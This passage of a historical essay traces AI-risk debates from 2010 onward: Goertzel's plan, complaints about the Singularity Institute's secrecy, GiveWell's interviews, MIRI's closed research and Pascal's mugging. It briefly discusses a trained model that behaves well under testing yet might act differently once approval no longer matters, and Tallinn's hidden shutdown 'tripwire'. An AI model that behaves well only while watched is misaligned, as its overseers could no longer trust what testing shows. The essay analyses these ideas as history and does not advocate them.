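Several commenters worried more about time. One thought that too little rigour would guarantee disaster, but that too much would guarantee that a less careful project finished first. Another asked why people didn't look harder at plans that might or might not turn out well, instead of one that would certainly be good if it succeeded but had almost no chance of succeeding. The reply was that the target was so small that, without a proof, the chance of a good outcome was also close to zero. That reply assumes the Scary Idea, which nobody had demonstrated.

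Even if every experiment in Goertzel's plan is safe, results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. Yudkowsky gave Hanson much the same reason in 2008 for not trusting tests. If a robot butler behaves well while its owner can switch it off, the owner still doesn't know how it would behave if nobody could. Testing also requires many trials. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 times, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, all under the conditions in which the system will later operate. No one can run those trials for a machine more intelligent than anything that exists.

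If progress is gradual, developers can learn something from each system about a slightly stronger one. Goertzel's method therefore depends on his view of takeoff. The institute's method, by contrast, offered little chance to learn from mistakes, a problem Karnofsky emphasized in 2012.

The last step of Goertzel's plan is the vaguest, because he didn't say how humanity would decide anything collectively. Later in the same post he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If so, the pause he offered as one of the choices wasn't really available, and the experiments would mostly help people build the next system.

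### The experiment with trained models

Developers of large language models have since done something like the first half of what Goertzel proposed. They build a model, watch how it behaves and train it further to correct what they dislike, without waiting for a proof of safety.

In October 2025 Goertzel cited these models as evidence for his side in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He said that the response made largely the same argument as his 2010 post. He wrote that training can influence a model's behaviour in meaningful ways, which "hints that value learning is tractable". He also argued that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, since mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth. But mammals evolved to look after their young, and an AI has no such history.

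Training provides better evidence. Developers can get a model to behave decently in many situations without first defining decency mathematically, which supports what Goertzel said in 2010 about teaching values through interaction. This is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a machine that cares about people and one that has learned to produce answers people approve of could behave identically in every test and differ only when approval no longer mattered.

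Goertzel doesn't regard today's language models as a fair test of his approach either. He thinks they lack the design that human-level AGI needs, and he objects to building systems around narrow aims such as predicting the next word or maximising a company's profit. His current system, Hyperon, is meant to have self-understanding and moral agency by design. He also wants many people to develop and govern AGI in the open, which he expects to make it safer.

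Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but as a reader pointed out in the comments, their book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. The reader had long suspected that developers could never align neural networks well enough, because they grow the networks rather than design them. Goertzel also wants to design more of the machine, so he is closer to this view than his tone suggests.

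In 2026 Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, asked Goertzel when he would give up some capability for safety. Goertzel said his projects hadn't reached that point, but described some early failures. His team was experimenting with OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with other kinds of memory and reasoning and can rewrite its own code. Sometimes it misunderstood what a user wanted and did something else. Occasionally it changed its code so badly that it stopped working. The team then had it test changes on a copy of itself first.

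Here Goertzel's method worked as he intended, on a problem that was easy to notice and did no harm. The team had not yet added the goal system meant to make the agent compassionate. Goertzel also found the agent much less interesting without internet access, which gives developers a reason not to isolate such systems while studying them.

Goertzel told Shapira that he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of whether goals stay stable when a system modifies itself. He had convinced himself that a superintelligence with the right design and compassionate goals would probably keep those goals. He couldn't show this for a machine barely at the human level, because it would have too little computing power to work out what its changes would do. He said MIRI had run into much the same difficulty, since its elegant results for nearly unlimited computers revealed little about practical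 ones. He would have preferred a theoretical solution, but no longer expected theory alone to provide one.

Goertzel also could not convince himself that an AGI that started out nasty would become kind as it grew more intelligent. Its initial values therefore matter a great deal on his view too, as the institute had been saying for years.

His forecast also leaves less time for study than his 2010 post suggested. He expects human-level AGI around 2029 and expects its abilities to increase massively within six to twelve months after that. He considers the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems before then, but unless somebody slows the process down, people will have at most a year to study the first human-level machines and decide together what to do about them.

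## Complaints of secrecy and insularity, 2010 to 2011

Two months before Goertzel complained that nobody had written down the argument for the Scary Idea, readers of the institute's forum were asking for something similar. Kruel wanted to know what evidence supported the institute's conclusions. Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics who posted as multifoliaterose, thought the institute's staff were driving away the people it most needed.

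### Claims that put people off

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Sinick argued that an advocate can do harm even when he is right, because people who hear a claim they find unbelievable tend to think less of the speaker's whole cause. The cause here was reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Sinick had met many clever people in graduate school whom he wanted to take that risk seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible, and Sinick believed this had made them less interested in the subject.

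Sinick's main example was Yudkowsky's answer to the question of what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky had said that Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up. He knew of nobody else who could take over the project. Sinick wrote that even if this was true, outsiders couldn't verify it and would suspect Yudkowsky of seeking status. Sinick concluded that donating to the institute probably did more harm than good, and advised donors to withhold their money until it required its staff to be more careful. Carl Shulman thought the institute's overall effect on the cause was positive.

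A donor and former visiting fellow at the institute defended the meteorite remark, taking it to be as much about who wanted to devote a lifetime to this research as about who was clever enough. That is a reasonable reading, but the project still depended on one person. If nobody else can do the work, it is also hard to see who could check it.

One commenter compared the situation to betting on Einstein to find a unified theory of physics. He may have been the best candidate, but he never found one, and people in other fields don't treat an open problem as one man's job. Another replied that there was no field yet, because so few people understood the problem, and expected this to improve within ten years. That was a good forecast, since by 2018 MIRI could name three other teams working on the technical problem, at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind.

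Sinick's evidence came from people he happened to know. One reader had the opposite experience and became interested in AI risk only because Yudkowsky's essays on rationality impressed him. Sinick accepted that such people existed and claimed only that the average effect was bad, but nobody had measured it. Yudkowsky himself apparently replied that he would rather have a few very good allies than many lukewarm ones, and was thinking about the top 5% of people. This doesn't really answer Sinick, because doctoral students in mathematics are a good group in which to look for that 5%.

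### Reasoning that outsiders couldn't check

Sinick's next post, on 17 August, was about the institute's priorities. As he understood it, the institute claimed that promoting Friendly AI was the best thing an organisation of its size could do to prevent a global catastrophe. He said this claim needed a numerical comparison with work on other dangers, such as nuclear war, and that the institute hadn't published one. Yudkowsky had said that superintelligence would arrive in one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Sinick could find no detailed explanation for this estimate.

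Some readers replied that extra money would go further on AI risk because so few people worked on it. That is a sensible consideration, but it can't replace a comparison with other risks. Even if a dollar reduced the risk from AI by ten times the fraction it would reduce another risk, it would be better spent on the other risk if that risk were more than ten times as likely.

Kruel asked more basic questions in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). He called its reasoning a castle in the air, in which the estimates all supported one another but he couldn't see what data any of them came from. No third party had examined the reasoning, yet people were giving the institute considerable amounts of money. He wondered why, if the danger was so clear, people such as Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil weren't using all their influence to warn others,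 or at least giving everything they had to the institute. He also asked why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky weren't worried enough to signal their support.

Yudkowsky answered point by point. He told Kruel to read his debate with Hanson. He said suspending judgement wasn't a realistic policy, and that Kruel should turn his doubts into a probability and donate wherever he expected a dollar to do the most good. Yudkowsky didn't expect scientists to review such long arguments, because they would gain no prestige from it. He said Kruel didn't seem to have read enough to judge the claims for himself.

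Yudkowsky said that the case for a hard takeoff rested on many "disjunctive" lines of reasoning, any one of which would be enough, and not on one long chain. A chain of seven steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 48% chance of holding, while three independent arguments that each have a 50% chance of being right give an 88% chance that at least one of them is. But a reader can't tell which calculation applies, or whether the arguments are independent, until somebody sets them out. In 2010 readers had to piece them together from hundreds of blog posts. Kruel returned to the subject in November with a post about what he wanted the institute to publish.

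Other readers partly answered Kruel's question about the experts. One reported that the philosopher David Chalmers gave human-level AI a somewhat better than even chance of arriving by 2100, and thought an intelligence explosion would then be quite likely. Chalmers probably wouldn't have spoken publicly about this for some time if the institute hadn't invited him to its conference. He said the topic carried a stigma because of its association with science fiction and the early failures of AI. The silence of other experts was therefore weaker evidence against the institute than Kruel supposed.

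Yudkowsky had at first taken Kruel for someone looking for an excuse not to help. In the comments on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel said he was a donor, and Yudkowsky apologised and said he would trust his first impressions less. He added that he gave a post like Kruel's much more consideration if he knew the writer actually helped. The apology was decent, but this is a poor way to filter criticism, because people with the most serious doubts about a charity don't usually give it money.

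Even readers who shared Kruel's doubts thought he could have written his post better and made more specific objections, and one asked whether it amounted to more than not bothering to read Yudkowsky's essays. But another commenter thought many people on the forum had similar doubts and kept quiet for fear of ridicule, and that the tone of the replies showed they might have been right to worry.

On 19 August Sinick argued that this kind of confidence was dangerous because people, including those who hope to save the world, fit new information into whatever story makes them feel best about themselves. He thought the only protection was to take pride in doubting oneself. He worried that Yudkowsky greatly overrated his own importance, although he later added that an essay in which Yudkowsky acknowledged his limits had reassured him. In another post he asked for more transparency and accountability,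 and suggested that the institute list its mistakes on its website, as GiveWell did.

### The removed post

By then, an incident in July had damaged some readers' trust. A forum user called Roko had speculated that a future superintelligence might have a reason to punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it, saying that thinking about the idea could be harmful. People later called the idea Roko's basilisk, after the legendary creature that kills anyone who sees it.

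A commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* called the affair an extreme public relations disaster. He enjoyed the forum and took AI risk more seriously because of it, but he thought a stranger who had read only about this episode would be irrational not to suspect "some loony cult thing". A long-time reader said the affair had made him significantly lower his estimate of the institute's chances of success. Others cared much less, including a donor who had read the deleted post and said it didn't change his mind because he had come across similar arguments before.

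Some LessWrong users argued that anyone who trusted Yudkowsky's judgement should conclude from the removal that the idea probably was dangerous. But the removal is also evidence about his judgement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader is 80% sure that the institute's judgement is sound. She thinks that a sound group would remove such a post 5% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. After the removal, the chance that its judgement is sound falls to

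(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 40%.

She could correct this figure by examining the idea and the reasons for removing it, but the ban made that much harder.

In *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?* (2011), Kruel listed behavior that an influential enemy could use against the institute, such as belittling mainstream experts and discouraging openness "by referring to the dangers of AI research". He suggested asking or paying independent experts to review the institute's work, making its finances easy to find, and explaining what it needed more money for. The finances weren't secret, since a reader of Sinick's post had found Yudkowsky's 2008 pay ($88,610) in the institute's tax filing.

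The forum also tolerated a good deal of criticism. Kruel's first post drew more than 500 comments, and several readers said they shared his doubts or Sinick's. Two of them compared LessWrong with published checklists for recognising cults; one concluded that it probably was a cult and the other that it probably wasn't. Another commenter noted that critics tended to speak up once somebody else had started. However, none of this amounted to an independent review of the institute's research.

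A commenter on Kruel's 2011 post pointed out that the institute listed no articles in peer-reviewed journals after ten years of work, though he thought its ideas were still almost a decade ahead of academic work on machine ethics. Ignoring the academic literature let the institute work faster. But without a readable guide with proper references, it had to keep answering the same elementary questions, such as why nobody could simply tell an AI to maximise human happiness. *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, another LessWrong post from early 2011, offered practical advice.

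### The case for withholding research

Lack of time alone might explain why the institute published so few papers, but in February 2011 its representatives gave Karnofsky a principled reason for withholding some work. When he suggested that they prove their ability with patents or commercial products, they replied that knowledge useful for building any AGI might help the wrong project finish first. They didn't oppose all publication and were trying to get papers into academic journals at the time, and they said their view could change.

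The argument makes sense if AI development is a race, but then whether to publish an insight depends on which kind of work it would speed up more. Suppose an unsafe AGI is 25 years away and a safe one 30. Publishing an insight that saves each project five years leaves the safe one just as far behind, with less time for anyone to do something about it. But if other people build on the insight, and it saves the safe project ten years and the unsafe one only two, the safe project finishes in 20 years and the unsafe one in 23.

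In 2011, publishing the institute's research would probably have helped AI safety more than it hurt. The institute had only a few researchers, so a dozen outsiders working on its problems could have more than doubled the effort. AI developers had little use for the kind of mathematics it was doing. The case for secrecy would have been much stronger if the institute had nearly finished an AGI design, but it was nowhere near that point.

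Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, which is a particular problem for a group that hopes to prove its machine safe. If each competent reader has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error in a proof, five readers will all miss it 17% of the time, and twenty will all miss it less than 0.1% of the time. The actual improvement would be smaller because readers tend to overlook the same things. Colleagues who have worked together for years are especially likely to share a mistaken assumption, so outside readers are more valuable than extra colleagues.

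Outsiders also can't tell a withheld result from no result. If a team publishes nothing whether it succeeds or fails, its silence gives them no reason to change their initial assumptions. Sinick, like GiveWell, assumed that a charity was falling far short of its promises unless good evidence showed otherwise. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, his later account of the dispute, he records the commenter Yvain's reply that nobody could have judged the Manhattan Project by counting "cities destroyed per year" while the work was going on.

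Yvain was right that donors couldn't ask for proof that the world had become safer. But the Manhattan Project did have outside checks. Many leading physicists examined one another's calculations, and officials who could see the work decided whether to keep funding it. The institute could have shown sensitive work to a few independent experts who promised not to share it, and let them say publicly whether it was any good. Kruel suggested something close to this, and it would have preserved most of the secrecy.

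The danger of helping a rival also doesn't justify secrecy about strategy. In November 2011, in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a LessWrong user worried that if the institute ever found plenty of money and talented researchers, it might start building a Friendly AI without properly weighing the costs and benefits, or reconsidering when it learned something new. The user wasn't convinced that even a world-class team would do more good than harm. The user wanted the institute to publish its reasons for every major strategic decision and the measures it used to judge its own work, very little of which would help anyone build an AGI. The institute's strategic plan from that August was a step in this direction, but it didn't cover whether or when the institute would build an AI itself.

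### Sinick's second thoughts

On 1 October 2010 Sinick published a list of eight mistakes he had made in his posts. He had started posting during the Singularity Summit, when the staff had no time to respond, and some readers thought he had done this on purpose. He hadn't balanced his criticism with praise, he had written while upset, and he had criticised Yudkowsky personally before trying anything gentler. He had also brought up charities for poor countries, which made people think he opposed work on existential risk.

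These are mostly faults of tone and presentation, but one concerns the facts. Sinick hadn't shown his drafts to anyone who supported the institute. When he talked with Shulman at length afterwards, he realised he had "crucial misconceptions" about its activities. The institute was doing valuable things he hadn't known about, and he had interpreted some of its policies too harshly. This seriously weakens his earlier claim that donations did more harm than good. It also supports his complaint about transparency, since he was interested enough to write four posts about the institute but still had to learn about its work in private conversations.

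In the same post, Sinick clarified his earlier statement that he had very little confidence in "Eliezer's Friendly AI project". One reader had thought he meant everything Yudkowsky did for the cause. Sinick thought Yudkowsky's advocacy might be very valuable, but he still expected an attempt to "unilaterally build a Friendly AI" with a dozen or fewer people to fail.

In February 2014 Sinick added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* saying he had discovered that his picture of the institute was "somewhat unrepresentative". He still considered his concerns legitimate, but thought they had mattered less than he once believed. He also wrote that the institute had changed a great deal since 2010 and that his criticisms no longer applied to MIRI. The note is relevant to anyone who uses his posts against the organisation, although he couldn't know in 2014 how secretive it would later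 become.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Soares gave a more careful version of the 2011 argument. He described MIRI's work as trying to become less confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a task, and said this might lead to two kinds of discovery. One is like interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower limit for each number so that the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more reliable but not faster, and a safety discovery of that kind would be harmless to publish. The other is like probability theory, which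 can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to developing programs that can. Soares thought it could take many years to find out which kind an insight was, so he wanted to be able to delay publication for a very long time.

He also offered a reason that the institute's representatives hadn't given Karnofsky. Researchers who expected to publish everything were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from it. He compared MIRI's current work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into a few equations.

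This is a better argument than the one from 2011, because secrecy could help the team even if no rival would ever have used its results. But the evidence for it was the researchers' own impression of how well they were thinking, and people who think freely can still be wrong. The comparison with Faraday also weakens the case for fearing leaks, because if outsiders can do almost nothing with early results, those results are unlikely to help them build an AGI soon. Soares was worried about the longer term, and he accepted that this danger mattered less if existing methods were already close to AGI.

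He acknowledged that MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists, find it harder to recruit, and be less useful to people working on the same problems elsewhere. Donors would also struggle to judge whether it deserved support. He expected most of these drawbacks to occur in full but still thought the benefits would outweigh them. The drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it was less short of money and less interested in outreach. It was therefore giving up outside scrutiny when it also had less need to satisfy donors.

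Some outsiders approved of the policy. One reader of *On MIRI's new research directions*, the LessWrong post that announced the update, found it quite sensible because good work requires focus. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that it seemed useful for an organisation to try this, if only to produce data about the consequences.

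The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes a December 2020 passage in which Soares wrote that the research effort MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Secrecy may not have been the cause, since the problem is very hard and groups that publish freely haven't solved it either. But outsiders can't examine the work MIRI didn't release, so they can't tell whether a reviewer would have spotted the trouble sooner, and other researchers may repeat the same failed approaches. For the same reason, Clark's experiment produced very little data. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure, since a secretive group could easily have kept quiet about it.

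MIRI then turned to influencing governments and the public, which made its credibility with outsiders much more important. A commenter on the 2024 update asked how MIRI expected to convince decision-makers when it published its main views as forum posts instead of peer-reviewed articles. Another replied that journals were far too slow for an organisation that needed to communicate in real time. A third found this a strange excuse, since MIRI had held these views for decades.

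## GiveWell's interviews with the institute and a major donor, 2010 to 2011

When Kruel complained in August 2010 that no third party had examined the institute's reasoning, Karnofsky had already begun to look into it for the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's usual method suits charities that do the same thing many times. If a charity treats children for intestinal worms, an evaluator can ask how many children it reached, what each treatment cost and whether those children became healthier than others. The institute hoped to help build a single machine, and might not know for decades whether its work had been useful. Karnofsky agreed with a reader who told him in July 2010 that Friendly AI didn't fit the standard method, and that even defining the right questions would be a huge step forward.

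He had given his first opinion that June, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He planned to attend its annual conference and said he might change his mind.

In the comments, Karnofsky explained that the arguments for charities working on existential risk bothered him because they would sound equally good whatever the facts were, including the facts about the plan and the people. An argument that every such charity can use gives a donor no reason to choose one over another. He preferred projects expected to produce tangible results within a few years, because people could use those results to correct mistakes. He had to find out what the institute did in order to judge it.

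### What the institute did with its money

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's programme for visiting fellows. The figures they discussed were rough:

| Expense | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's salary | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar's salary (president) | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey's salary (chief operating officer) | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon's salary | $36,000 |
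| Visiting fellows, at $15,000 a month | $180,000 |
| All expenses | $500,000 |

The four salaries and the cost of the fellows make up about four-fifths of the total. None of these people was highly paid, and some of the fellows received only room and board.

The institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Without his money, it would have fallen between $50,000 and $250,000 short of its expenses. Even so, its representatives had no immediate plans for more money. They liked to keep a small surplus in case they met somebody they wanted to hire, and they were considering better living and working quarters.

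Karnofsky concluded that the institute wasn't yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors that it was, in stock analysts' terms, a "hold", meaning that they should keep giving, or a "sell".

Some of the institute's sympathisers found the interview discouraging. In the LessWrong thread *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader was disappointed that the institute had no definite plan for using more money, and another said its secrecy left donors with no idea what their gifts achieved. A third replied that research doesn't grow like a health programme, because it depends on finding the right people and having the money to hire them when they turn up. That is true, but as someone else pointed out, the institute could at least have described the people it would have hired and what its earlier fellows had accomplished.

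### Endorsements, patents and products

Karnofsky said he knew too little about AI to rely on his own opinion of the research. He therefore looked for signs that the institute's staff had rare insight or ability, such as achievements that many people had attempted and few had managed. He suggested patents, publications, commercially successful inventions and endorsements from impressive people. He thought people with the necessary talent should be able to produce some of these, though he didn't think the mission strictly required any of them. He also thought that trying would hold the staff accountable to something other than their own intuitions.

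The representatives said their most impressive supporters were Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, and had found nobody. They also said Google had hired a friend of their community for its AGI team. Karnofsky doubted the relevance of their existing publications, which were in philosophy.

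They attributed their lack of other achievements partly to changes of direction. For example, Yudkowsky had begun to create a programming language called Flare but dropped it when he decided he was solving the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted this as a reason but said an outsider would still have to wait for results.

Vassar also suggested proving the staff's competence through a panel of experts that would make sense of confusing research on subjects such as diet. A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that it is hard to stand out in fields where people quickly find out whether they were right, because those fields already have a lot of skilled people, and that in other fields nobody can tell that a newcomer is doing better.

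Karnofsky's favourite test was whether the staff could build something harmless and useful along the way, such as software for speech recognition or translation. He said they should be able to if they had unique insights into AGI. Customers could see whether the software worked, and the sales would help pay for the research. The representatives were reluctant to do this because they feared helping the wrong project.

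Donors would have learned more about the staff's talent from a successful product than from a failed one. A good translation program from such a small group would have been remarkable, but a bad one would have shown little, because the staff would have been competing with much larger companies at a job quite unlike their mathematical research. Building it could also have taken up all of their time.

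Translation turned out to be more closely related to AGI than Karnofsky assumed. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, and the same design later became the basis of large language models. Karnofsky was right that insight into general intelligence could show up in a translation program, but the representatives also had some reason to doubt that such a program would be harmless.

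### Who spoke for the institute?

The interview came up again in December 2011, when the institute was trying to raise $100,000. According to MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011), the money would pay for a redesigned website, new research papers and a larger conference in San Francisco. A LessWrong reader advised donors to look at the GiveWell interview first, and thought it a bad sign that the institute had no immediate plans for new money.

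Muehlhauser replied that Murray's answers were "problematic" and didn't represent the institute's positions well, and that the institute had since published a strategic plan. In *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, an appeal Louie had posted on the institute's behalf, he said that calling this an interview with the institute was a lie. He wrote that Murray had only been running a summer programme, and that Karnofsky might as well have asked a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. He also claimed that Karnofsky had chosen Murray himself and that no leader of the institute had seen the notes before publication.

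Karnofsky then explained that he had asked Vassar whom he should meet, and that Vassar had chosen Murray. Justin Shovelain and a donor to the institute were also present. Karnofsky sent the notes to Murray, who asked him to show them to Willey and Vassar as well. Both sent corrections, which Karnofsky included. Louie thanked him and admitted that he hadn't known any of this.

Murray may have been a poor choice, but the institute's president made that choice and reviewed the result. Muehlhauser's point that the interview was out of date is more reasonable, since the institute by then had a new executive director and a plan. But the new appeal also didn't explain well what an extra donation would do. One supporter pointed out that the conference usually broke even or made a little money, so it hardly needed donations.

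### Tallinn's terminal disease

Karnofsky had told the institute that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. He and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until late June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the whole exchange.

Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced any papers or tools that would help to make AI friendly. Tallinn said his knowledge of its research was limited. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, of which many AI developers were unaware. As a programmer, he could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the subject. He also reported that Google's lead AGI developer had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn was the institute's best endorser, but he mostly supported its warning and couldn't say much about the quality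 of its research.

Tallinn wanted the institute to develop safety tools, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AGI down if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect. This seemed to Karnofsky like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet, or even before anyone had built a computer.

Tallinn said he didn't see it as an ordinary technological problem. He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, which made him feel like someone with a terminal disease, who would look for a cure even if it wasn't the ideal time to start. He also didn't care whether the institute produced anything it could sell, since nobody demands that a cure for a deadly disease have a second use.

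The comparison explains Tallinn's urgency, but it doesn't show that the institute's work would help. A dying patient has good reason to try a doubtful drug if the only alternative is to do nothing, but donors had other choices, such as spreading the warning, supporting different researchers or saving their money until somebody understood the problem better.

Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky now works there too, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei questioned the comparison. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from the one imagined, and the actions meant to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set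 it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but he said that people who know nothing about bombs don't help the bomb squad by thinking up ideas for it before the squad arrives.

The last of these possibilities had some basis in fact, given Yudkowsky's role in the founding of DeepMind. Amodei's prediction about the concepts is only partly right. Developers still worry about whether an AI's goals match what people want. But nobody wrote down the goals, if any, of the large networks they train, and the institute's picture of an AI that preserves an exact goal while rewriting its code fits these systems poorly.

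Tallinn replied that human intelligence had transformed the planet in 100,000 years, and that machines far above the human level would surely transform it again. So he thought it was up to the sceptics to show that the institute's work couldn't be useful. But a dangerous problem doesn't make every attempt to solve it worth funding, and to decline, a donor needs only some reason to think the money would do more good elsewhere.

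### Would better tools overtake the research?

Karnofsky expected the work to be useless mainly because he thought people would have much better tools long before anyone built an AGI. In most fields, he expected a person working with a computer to surpass unaided people before a computer did so alone. An AI that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, might quickly repeat everything the institute had discovered and go much further.

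On this view, the value of early work depends on when the tools arrive. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and new tools will make researchers ten times as productive. Count a year of research without the tools as one unit of progress. If the tools come five years before AGI, the first 15 years of research contribute 15 of 65 units, or 23%. If they come one year before, the first 19 years contribute 19 of 29 units, or about two-thirds. Early work could also be worth more than its share if it helps later researchers choose what to study.

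Tallinn accepted that better tools might overtake the institute, but wanted a convincing account of how that would happen. Most developers of specialised AI he had talked to were unaware of the safety problem, so they might not use their tools on it. He gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and thought it was too risky to wait. Karnofsky found that estimate reasonable, but expected many revolutionary specialised programs to come first, even if AGI was less than 20 years away.

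He was right that very useful AI would come before AGI, though the language models that now help with research are much more general than the specialized systems he had in mind. These models haven't resolved the institute's questions.

Much of the correspondence was about whether the first AGI would act by itself or only suggest actions to people, a distinction that became important in Karnofsky's 2012 critique. In June Tallinn tried to sum up the dispute. He thought Karnofsky must be at least 99% sure that the first AGI would only make suggestions, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous AI. Tallinn gave all this less than a 10% chance because so many things had to be true at once, and probably less than 1% after considering the other evidence.

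Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position, though perhaps close enough for the time being. He thought the most likely outcome was that specialised AI would overtake the institute's work. He also saw a strong possibility that everyone had the framework wrong and the conversation would seem silly in 50 years. His view therefore didn't depend on every item on Tallinn's list, because several futures would each make the institute's research irrelevant.

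Karnofsky thought that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about how people would use AI and how to act when probabilities are low or unclear. Tallinn saw little value in analysing the disagreement further, since one concrete difference about probability was enough to explain it. In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, another LessWrong thread, a reader noted that if better tools will one day do the research, as Karnofsky argued, then identifying the problem may have been 99% of the institute's value, and the institute had already done that.

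### Pascal's mugging

Some people argued that none of this mattered because saving humanity would be so valuable that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky called this a Pascal's mugging, an argument that people must act because a tiny or unknowable probability is multiplied by an enormous stake.

The name comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. In the standard story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. His claim is almost certainly false, but he can always name a bigger number, and he needs only a few symbols to write one so large that multiplying it by any ordinary small probability still gives an enormous result. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue that ends with the philosopher Blaise Pascal handing over his wallet.

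In August 2010 readers of GiveWell's post argued about whether donations to reduce existential risk were like this. One said a donor needed only to believe that the expected reduction in risk was more than negligible. Another asked what would happen if a charity's efforts accidentally caused the end of life. This objection is serious because enormous stakes give more weight to the chance of doing harm as well as the chance of doing good.

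The philosopher Nick Beckstead compared such donations to voting. In some American states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Voting can still be reasonable if the result matters to many millions of people, and nobody calls it a mugging. Beckstead then imagined an effort with the same 1 in 10 million chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. On average, it would lower the risk by

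1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much. He admitted that voting differs in that millions of people do it, whereas few work on existential risk.

With about 7 billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves seven lives on average. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, a donor could save as many there with $35,000. Beckstead's example therefore shows that a small chance can be worth taking, but it doesn't make the institute the best choice unless donations reduce the risk by more than this or one also counts future generations.

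Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities as such. If he trusted the figures, he would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He felt mugged when he had no idea of the probability and somebody still expected him to act because the stakes were so high.

Beckstead answered that people can often give a minimum probability even when they can't give an estimate. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more. Karnofsky said he couldn't comfortably name any minimum for the institute's chance of success, however small. Taken literally, this can't be right, because someone typing a million random characters on a 100-key keyboard has a 1 in 10^2,000,000 chance of producing any particular program of that length, and the institute's staff could surely do better. But a donor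 needs a minimum high enough for the institute to compete with other charities, and Beckstead's argument doesn't supply one.

### Discounting rough estimates

A year later Karnofsky offered a more formal answer in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He began by observing that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer-rating website adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's overall average, to every beer. By the same method, the first restaurant would score 4.70 and the second 3.97.

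Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value in a similar way, and Amodei worked out the mathematics. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now claims that a certain action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of *X* too. The best combined estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared):

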